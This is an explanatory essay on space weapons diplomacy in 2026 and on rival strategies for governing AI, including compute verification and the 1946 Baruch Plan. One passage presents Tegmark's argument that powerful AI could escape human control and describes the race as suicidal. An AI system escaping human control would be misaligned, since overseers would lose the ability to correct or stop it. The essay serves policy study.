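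Most of the expense comes from a problem that also made orbital bombs unattractive: a satellite in low orbit is out of range of any given place most of the time. If an interceptor could catch a rising missile only when the launch was within 800 kilometres of the point beneath it, an invented figure, it would cover a circle of about 2 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so even with no overlap it would take some 250 interceptors to keep one within reach of every launch site. Stopping ten missiles fired together from one place would take ten times as many. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American research organization, told Reuters that covering any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors".

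Supporters of Golden Dome see it as a shield against nuclear attack, and nothing in current law prevents the United States from building it. But its interceptors in orbit could probably hit satellites too, so other governments have to plan for both uses. The programme also moves the United States further from accepting a ban on weapons in orbit, since it could not work under one.

### Two years of talks in Geneva

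Governments disagree about what a new rule should cover. Western countries generally want to begin with states' behavior, such as creating debris or approaching someone else's satellite without warning. Russia and China want a binding treaty on what states may deploy. The UN General Assembly set up a separate working group for each approach, then replaced both with a single group for 2024 to 2028. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the new group's task is to recommend ways of preventing an arms race in space "in all its aspects". The group meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year.

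The first session, in April 2025, achieved little. *Open in Name Only*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes a week lost to arguments over procedure. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute, records that delegates moved on to substantive issues that July. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares and a co-author thought the July session made only cautious progress and that delegates stayed silent about some of the main threats.

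By the third session, in July 2026, outsiders were trying to speed up the group's work. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at an event in Geneva. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, said these papers would help the group move from "general reflections" to possible outcomes. The Philippine space agency, PhilSA (2026), reported that the Philippines used the session to raise the protection of satellite services for civilians and humanitarian work.

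According to the United Nations timetable, the latest session ran from 23 to 27 November 2026. *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in the trade publication Breaking Defense, says the process had arguably produced very little after its second year. West thought the opposing sides were so far apart that they seemed to live in two different worlds. The group has two more years, but the events of that autumn made its job harder.

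### The American announcement

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, told a conference near Washington that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces against hostile action. When his host asked for more, Meink said only that the phrase was "very well thought out". He did not disclose what kind of weapons they were, how many there were or when they had reached orbit.

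Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* notes that no American official had previously acknowledged having weapons in space. Officials had spoken of systems that could be used against satellites, which left room for doubt. Because American policy for several years has been to avoid creating debris, the foundation thinks the weapons are probably jammers, which drown out a satellite's radio signals, or devices that feed it false ones. This inference is sensible but unconfirmed. Russia and China probably have jammers in orbit too, so the main novelty may be the use of the word "weapons".

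A day after Meink spoke, General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association takes this as a sign that the United States might disable other countries' satellites that help an enemy fight. Two days after Meink's speech, CNN reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before an Iranian missile attack that March wounded twelve Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia. The Reagan administration gave a similar reason in 1984 for keeping anti-satellite weapons.

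Russia's response was fairly mild. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported on 16 September that the Russian government thought an arms race in space could still be stopped. At the United Nations on 21 October, a Russian diplomat called for binding commitments not to place weapons of any kind in space. RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026) adds that 37 states belong to a Russian initiative whose members promise not to be the first to place weapons there. Russia's 2021 test did not break that promise, because the missile was launched from the ground. The promise has had a logical flaw since Meink's announcement, because no country can now be the first.

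### The Chinese test

Reuters reported on 4 December that a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile in late October towards a missile that China had launched from Earth. Its report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the test. The satellite is roughly the size of an SUV and had been in orbit since March. Chinese state media had described its mission as scientific experiments related to the space environment. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that three days before its 4 December report, Reuters had described only a weapon that might be able to attack another satellite.

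Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, publicly confirmed the test on 5 December. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the capability did not necessarily surprise him but its "brazenness" did. Paparo said China had tried to hide the firing behind a launch from the ground. The ground-launched missile may have been the target, as Reuters' sources said, or cover for the test, or both. Independent observers have matched the satellite's path to a reported missile test on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed the connection.

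Reuters could not determine whether the projectile hit anything, and Paparo did not say. *China tested space weapon in October* (ABC News, 2026) cites sources who said the test left no dangerous debris field. This is only weak evidence that the projectile missed, because fragments from a missile that had not reached orbit would mostly fall back to Earth.

Reuters described China's weapon test as the first publicly known attempt to shoot down a missile from orbit. That is safer than US Admiral Paparo's claim that it was the first use of a weapon from space. The Soviets had a gun on a space station in the 1970s, and in 2020 the American military accused Russia of testing a satellite-launched weapon that could attack another satellite. China's foreign ministry had not answered repeated requests for comment, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US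 admiral says* (2026).

### Why neither country broke the treaty

Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but allows conventional ones. Nobody has suggested that either country's weapons were nuclear. Other rules govern how states may use conventional weapons.

| Rule | American weapons in orbit | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Allowed, if conventional | Allowed, if conventional |
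| UN Charter, which Article III applies to space | Limits using them against another state | China fired at its own missile, by Reuters' account |
| Pledge of 2022 on destructive tests | Covers missiles launched from Earth, not weapons in orbit | China never made the pledge, and it fired from orbit |
| PPWT, which governments never adopted | Would ban them | Would ban placing the interceptor in orbit |

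The Secure World Foundation stresses that a state can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully. China might also have had to consult other governments before its test if it had reason to think the test could cause harmful interference with their activities. It would be hard to argue that China had this duty, because no dangerous debris was reported.

The treaty's preamble refers to peaceful purposes. The United States has always understood the phrase to mean non-aggressive, an interpretation that American officials adopted to protect their spy satellites. That interpretation now covers weapons on both sides. Meink presented the American weapons as defensive, and China could justify a missile interceptor in the same way.

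### Holding back while ahead

On 5 December Meink, speaking on the same panel as Paparo, said the United States and its allies had "really restricted our development of space weapons" because they wanted to keep other countries from developing them. He said other countries had kept testing for decades, and that it eventually became irresponsible not to respond. He confirmed that the United States had tested weapons in space but would not say what kind.

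According to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, had drawn a different lesson at the United Nations on 21 October, arguing that events had proved voluntary rules could not prevent weapons in space. He blamed the United States for treating space as a place to fight and for admitting that it had weapons there. He wanted negotiations on the PPWT, and rules made by all countries instead of by "small circles". Within about ten days of his speech, China tested a weapon from orbit that its own draft treaty would have banned.

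Both accounts contain some truth. The United States abandoned interceptors in 1993, has not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and gave up further destructive missile tests in 2022. But cost was a major reason for abandoning the interceptors, and successive governments refused to turn restraint into a binding rule. American officials also preferred to keep rivals uncertain about what the country could do in space. Chinese planners saw a secretive rival with the world's largest military space budget and had no good way of knowing that it was holding back, so its example could do little to influence them.

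Li is right that voluntary rules did not stop either country. But China is poorly placed to make this argument, because it voted against the most successful of those rules and never joined it. Its support for a treaty may still be sincere. Carter sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s while approving tests of one, partly for leverage, and China may be doing something similar. China may instead expect the United States to reject any treaty, which would let it propose one without risk.

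The United States and China can each point to something the other did first. Shiyan-33 reached orbit six months before Meink's announcement, so the announcement cannot explain why China built the satellite, though it may have affected when China used it. Trump ordered work on orbital interceptors in January 2025, fourteen months before the launch. His order might have sped up China's work on the satellite, but that work had probably already begun.

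American officials insist that the United States still leads. "We're leading in space right now," Trump said when reporters asked him about the Chinese test. Meink told Reuters that the United States remained ahead in interceptors and was launching more than 200 satellites in three months, about half as many as it had launched in the previous ten years. But he was alarmed by how fast China was delivering new weapons. So the United States gave up its restraint, or at least its silence, while it still believed it was ahead. The earlier illustration with invented numbers assumed that a leader facing years of parity might accept a lasting ban to protect itself, but in 2026 the United States saw parity approaching and chose to build faster.

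That choice was understandable, because the old objections to the PPWT, about verification and ground-launched missiles, still applied. After the October test, an American president who proposed a ban would also be asking the Senate to trust a government that had described a weapon as a science satellite. These difficulties were smaller when only the United States was close to building interceptors, because it could have offered to give up something its rivals feared and could not yet match.

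Samson told Smith that the United States "stands to lose the most" from a war in space, because it depends on satellites more than any other country and has invested the most in them. She expected China and Russia to use Meink's words either as proof of American bad behavior or as an excuse for their own weapons. Five weeks later, Li used Meink's words as proof of American bad behavior.

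## Two AI strategies: lead first or agree early

Kennedy argued that a country must be ahead to influence the rules, and some people make much the same argument about artificial intelligence. They want the United States and its allies to build the most powerful AI first and then offer terms to everyone else. Others want many governments to agree on limits while the technology is still developing. Being ahead in AI can mean having the most capable AI models or having more computing power, which depends on specialized chips and the data centers that house them.

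### Win first, then offer terms

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of lead-then-shape in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage in a reply, *The Hopium Wars*.

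The coalition would then use AI to become militarily superior, which Amodei called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies" than to fight a stronger enemy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

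Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument that June in *Situational Awareness*, which has a section headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He reasoned that a country two years ahead could spend some of that time making its systems safe, but a country two months ahead could not. He thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and in return would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He considered an early treaty fanciful because a lead of a few months could become permanent, so both sides would be too tempted to break it.

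Both men stood to gain from a policy of building quickly. Amodei's company sells AI, and Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, though it doesn't show they are wrong.

For the strategy to work, the coalition has to get ahead and stay ahead long enough to negotiate. Its rivals have to want what it offers, or fear what it could do, more than they want powerful AI of their own. Finally, the coalition has to use its bargaining power to restrain AI, including its own. In 2024 Amodei explained the first three steps in some detail, but he was much clearer about what rivals would give up than about what the coalition would give up.

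Amodei said more about restraint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that withholding chips from autocracies would slow them down for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. He also wanted democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens or for mass propaganda, and to use that precedent to create an international taboo. He would treat some of the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

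In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed making the coalition something closer to a club with rules. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The club would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined. The United States used much the same method with the Artemis Accords.

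Anthropic cannot make that offer itself. It acknowledged in a 2026 statement of its policy priorities that only governments can negotiate international agreements and export controls. The American government soon showed that it might not share its lead as Amodei hoped. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Chinese academic commentary, reports that the day after Amodei published his June essay, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government may have good security reasons for such an order, but prospective coalition members would reasonably wonder whether they could rely on American technology.

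### Washington wants to set the standards

The Trump administration's version of the strategy leaves out the last step. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments by researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, opens by arguing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad ..." The plan then compares the contest to the space race, which it says the United States won.

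The White House's summary of *America's AI Action Plan* calls for using the American advantage to build "an enduring global alliance". The government would do this mainly by exporting American chips, models and software, while denying advanced computing to its adversaries. In 2026 the White House's *AI Action Plan* page still predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards.

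Standards of this kind are mostly technical and commercial. A country that builds its hospitals and offices around American AI has a reason to keep using it, much as Gilpin thought states follow a leader that controls things they need. But this reliance does not commit anyone to limit what AI can do. The plan calls for testing the most powerful models for risks such as help with biological weapons, and for working with allies on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It contains no offer to China or promise of American restraint.

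Some of the CNAS researchers doubted that other countries would follow as readily as the White House expected. Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for American "dominance" in public and asking allies to build on American technology. Geoff Gertz thought trade disputes had already made partners question whether they could trust the United States. If they are right, a larger American lead could make some countries more anxious to avoid depending on the United States.

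The administration also wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It complained that too many efforts, at the UN and elsewhere, had produced burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct. Michael Depp of CNAS called this "a rhetorical doubling down" more than a change of policy. He wrote that earlier American governments had also opposed enforceable UN rules on AI, especially for autonomous weapons, while proposing voluntary codes of their own.

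### Agree before interests harden

Verity Harding, who once led public policy at the AI company DeepMind, takes the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). In her account, political leaders negotiated at the United Nations in the middle of the Cold War and agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. She argues that today's politicians can likewise decide what AI is for without waiting until their countries trust each other.

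This strategy also depends on three steps. Governments have to agree before companies and armed forces have too much invested in what the rules would forbid. The countries with the most advanced AI have to join. And the rules have to apply to later systems that their drafters could not have foreseen. Young's argument about uncertainty supports the first step.

Several groups pressed governments to act quickly in 2025. That September, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviors to prohibit. In October the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, published a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. By early December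 2026, governments had not reached either agreement.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly had taken a much more modest first step. It created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities every year, and a Global Dialogue at which governments would discuss the results. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The panel cannot tell governments what to do about the dangers it describes.

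The United States opposed even this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The following February, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

China has presented itself as the friendlier power. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal mainly concerned sharing technology and coordinating rules, and it did not limit how powerful AI systems could become.

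China's offer may be sincere, but China also has an interest in rules that treat access to technology as a common right, because it cannot buy the best American chips. Countries that lagged in space also tended to want rules that limited what the leader could do, but China's proposal would do more to spread AI than to restrict it.

Early rules may also address the wrong risks. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed useless requirements and overlooked the real dangers. He said Anthropic had repeatedly run into this problem with its voluntary safety policy. Chester Ward had made the same argument about space law before Sputnik. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding national rules, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models and government power to block their release.

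### How far ahead is the United States?

The White House says the United States leads in data centers, computing hardware and models. The size of the lead varies greatly among the three.

The lead over China is largest in computing. In January 2026, Amodei estimated that China was several years behind in its ability to mass-produce the most advanced chips. He thought the supply of chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest constraint on powerful AI.

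The lead in models is shorter. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones that the public could use. In July 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were more capable and more widely used than American ones. Outsiders cannot easily measure the true gap because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

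A lead of several years in chips might leave time to negotiate, but a lead of some months in models probably would not. Which lead matters more depends partly on how AI develops. Amodei thinks the leader could pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next, and more computing power would speed this up. He also suggested that a country three years behind in powerful AI might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. If he is right, even a short lead could become decisive, but a rival would have more reason to take desperate measures before that happened.

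The White House made a less ambitious assumption in its Action Plan, that adversaries would soon have AI as dangerous as today's American models. On that assumption, the United States can use its lead to prepare for other countries having dangerous AI, but cannot count on stopping them from getting it.

American governments have also been inconsistent about protecting the lead. In January 2026 Amodei complained that policymakers had largely rejected chip controls and other restraints because so much money was at stake. Yet in June he credited existing controls with a major part in the American lead and called on Congress to tighten them. In 2025 Gertz noted that a reversal over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China had confused allies. The coalition would need its members to give up profitable sales for years, and the United States, which would lead it, has found that difficult.

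### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature, but it does not cover national defence. Governments have discussed military AI separately, in talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. When the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, they had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

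Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to begin negotiating a legally binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says they wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. The UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross also wanted binding rules.

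The convention works by consensus, so a few determined opponents were enough to prevent this. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Those objections forced the organizers to cancel some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International that also lists Israel as an opponent.

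The conference reached a compromise early on 21 November, after negotiators had spent much of the night on a few words. A group of government experts will draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

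The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as those that have the technology. India faced a similar division in 1966 over conventional weapons in orbit. But the two leading military powers in that case did not have to agree on much, since either could have blocked a treaty alone.

Serious negotiations may also have started too late. Armed forces are already using weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, so their governments know what they would lose from a ban. Some observers and former military officials want willing states to negotiate elsewhere if the convention fails. This approach produced a strong treaty on anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many countries, but not several of those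 most likely to build them.

### Would a rival stop?

Tegmark's main objection to lead-then-shape is that nobody may be able to control the winning AI. In an ordinary arms race, he writes, the winner is better off than the loser. He calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides would lose if either built a system that escaped human control. He thinks AI more capable than people in every field will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and that hurrying makes this more likely.

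Amodei takes this danger seriously too, but thinks stopping is impossible. He wrote in January 2026 that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them.

Two people who fear the same outcome can reach opposite conclusions, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and losing control of AI is worth −100 to each country. An agreement that both keep is worth 0. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 if nobody loses control. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 6 − 106*q*, so the country prefers the agreement once *q* is above about 5.7 percent. At even odds of winning, it prefers the agreement if there is any chance of losing control.

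Now suppose the rival will race regardless. A country that holds back gets −10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is always worse than racing, unless its own decision to race makes losing control more likely. Amodei's argument depends on this case, in which believing in the danger is no reason to stop because stopping doesn't remove it.

Tegmark replies that a rival has its own reasons to stop. A country racing alone would be certain to win, so it could expect 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is negative once the risk *q* is above about 9 percent. If both governments put the risk higher than that, neither would want to race alone, and an agreement would need little enforcement. But each would have to be confident that the other saw the danger the same way. A government that thought the risk was 2 percent would still want to race, and its rival would then have to race as well.

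### Positions in between

Tegmark wants each country to start with its own safety standards for AI, like those for drugs and aircraft, rather than with a treaty. Each would forbid any AI that its makers cannot show they can control. Governments would do this for their own citizens' sake. Once the United States and China had both done so, they could align their standards and press other countries to follow. This avoids having to get many governments to agree at the outset, but it ends with two leading powers setting rules for the rest, which is close to what the first strategy's supporters want.

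Amodei has also moved towards the middle, from the lead-first side. He still wants a lead, but he would give up part of it to be more cautious, and he wants taboos that apply to democracies as well as their rivals. He and Tegmark still disagree mainly about when to make China an offer. Under Amodei's plan, China would have to choose between joining on the coalition's terms and falling further behind, whereas Tegmark thinks China would have reason to cooperate while it is still competing.

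Another proposal is a conditional treaty, which Otto Barten, who runs a Dutch organization concerned with AI risk, suggested in *Time* in November 2024. Governments would promise now to halt the most dangerous AI training later, if their safety institutes judged that humans were close to losing control. Countries could go on competing until then. But they would have to keep the promise just when the leading country had the most to gain by breaking it.

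In the autumn of 2026 the American government seemed to be trying both strategies at once. On 26 September CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a channel, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes as a line between the two governments for AI incidents. The two sides also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither side accepted any limit on what it could build. Within a week Trump had dismissed the idea of working with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with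 China on AI safety* (2026).

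## How far the space record applies to AI

President Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). About a week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

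At the APEC summit, Trump said he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The difference matters because Trump might still accept a deal with China if he objects only to global rules.

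The superpowers of the 1960s agreed on narrow limits while competing in almost everything else. Their record is a guide to AI only where the conditions that led to those agreements still hold.

| Condition | Space and Antarctica, about 1960 | AI, late 2026 | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Two space powers, twelve countries in Antarctica | Two leading countries, several leading companies, many followers | Agreeing early, before the number grows |
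| Private companies | Few, and dependent on governments | Companies build the leading systems | Neither |
| Military and commercial value | Low for most of what the treaties banned | High | Neither |
| Visibility of violations | Launches visible, satellites' contents hidden | Large data centers visible, their work hidden | Leading first, until better checks exist |
| Rules before deployment | Yes for bombs in orbit, no for spy satellites | No for today's AI, still possible for superintelligence | Agreeing early, on systems nobody has built |
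| Speed at which a lead changes | Years | Months for models, years for chips | Agreeing early, unless a lead feeds on itself |

### Who builds AI, and what it is worth to them

Few countries now have enough chips to build the most powerful AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). But engineers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, so the number of governments and companies that a treaty would have to cover is likely to rise. Export controls could slow that rise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that concentrating chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement needs. Export controls meant to preserve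 a lead could therefore also make an agreement easier, if the leader wanted one.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists private leadership among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. Governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and would probably push ahead whatever governments did. In 1979 a space enthusiasts' society and one aerospace company helped stop the United States from joining the Moon Agreement, although nobody was close to mining the Moon. AI companies already have customers and revenue to protect. This makes both strategies harder, because a leading government would have to restrain its own companies whether it signed a treaty early or dictated terms later.

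AI is also much more useful than the weapons that governments gave up in 1967. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful, so a leader may never feel that it has enough. The closest cases in space are therefore anti-satellite weapons and missile defences, which looked useful and which the leading country usually refused to limit.

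Much of AI is already in use, so governments can no longer write rules for it in advance. They could still do so for superintelligence, but they would first have to define it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their new dialogue. The American text says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text says "AI", because Trump uses the grander term for all AI. This mismatch does no harm in an announcement, but in a treaty it would cause the same trouble as the lack of a definition of a space weapon.

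### What could an inspector see?

In 1963 American officials accepted a ban on bombs in orbit without requiring inspections, partly because they could watch launches and count satellites. A spy satellite can photograph a data center too, but the picture will not show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. A finished model is a file that someone can copy and run in another building.

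In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which agreements governments could check today and which they could check after five years of serious work. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" later, since armed forces will not want rivals examining their weapons' software. The Shenzhen understanding about military decisions is therefore the hardest kind of agreement to check. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that cheaters could spread training across many small sites, so some real agreements might be easier to verify.

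Most proposals concentrate on chips, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Inspectors could immediately start visiting the data centers that governments declare, counting the chips and installing cameras to record any removals. Later, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send false answers from somewhere else.

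Checking what the chips do is harder. A data center could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on machines that both countries trust. They would then work out whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden training run. Another method is to wire chips together in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers text questions, but the groups could not easily train a large model together.

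Most of these methods are not ready. Nobody has built a data center that two rival governments both trust, and Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, writes that the remaining research problems need significant progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips without processors that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret this raw evidence.

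### The problem of hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that inspectors would probably fail first at finding hidden chips. (Barten also proposed the conditional treaty.) They are more confident about tracking new chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies make the special memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, but they would also have to find the chips people bought before the agreement.

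A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that is unusually large for the size of the building. Satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner tried to hide the site, inspectors could not rule out even one with 100,000, although hiding that many would be difficult. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

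How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Four of the proposals would ban training runs that use more than a set number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a rough figure for an H100.

| Limit on calculations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
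|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The higher limit is much easier to police, but better methods could make models below it dangerous within a few years. The lower limit comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and someone with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it in a month. The draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, but this would not cover chips the inspectors had not found. Governments could also restrict research that lets developers train models with less computing power, though ideas are much easier to hide than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check compliance with such a rule.

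A secret data center that could train one dangerous model is like the hidden anti-satellite weapons that worried Carter's advisers, so a rough check would not be enough.

### When a monopolist offered control

The June 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy is the hardest case for Kennedy's claim, because no country has had a lead in space or AI as clear as America's monopoly on the bomb.

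The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a government power agency. Their consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe inspections alone would work. They wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, while countries kept their peaceful reactors under licence. The agency would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

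Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman to represent the United States, made the terms tougher. On 14 June he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no great power able to veto the punishment. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making them for most of the time until then.

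Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons immediately and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Soviets objected to the order of steps in Baruch's plan, to losing the veto at a United Nations where most members sided with the Americans, and to inspectors who might find targets for an attack. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought their objection to the order had some merit. He argued that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

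The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. In August 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and they list few changes that might have. One, which is close to the opposite of Kennedy's view, is rough equality between the two countries in both nuclear and conventional forces, because a fair exchange would then have been easier to find.

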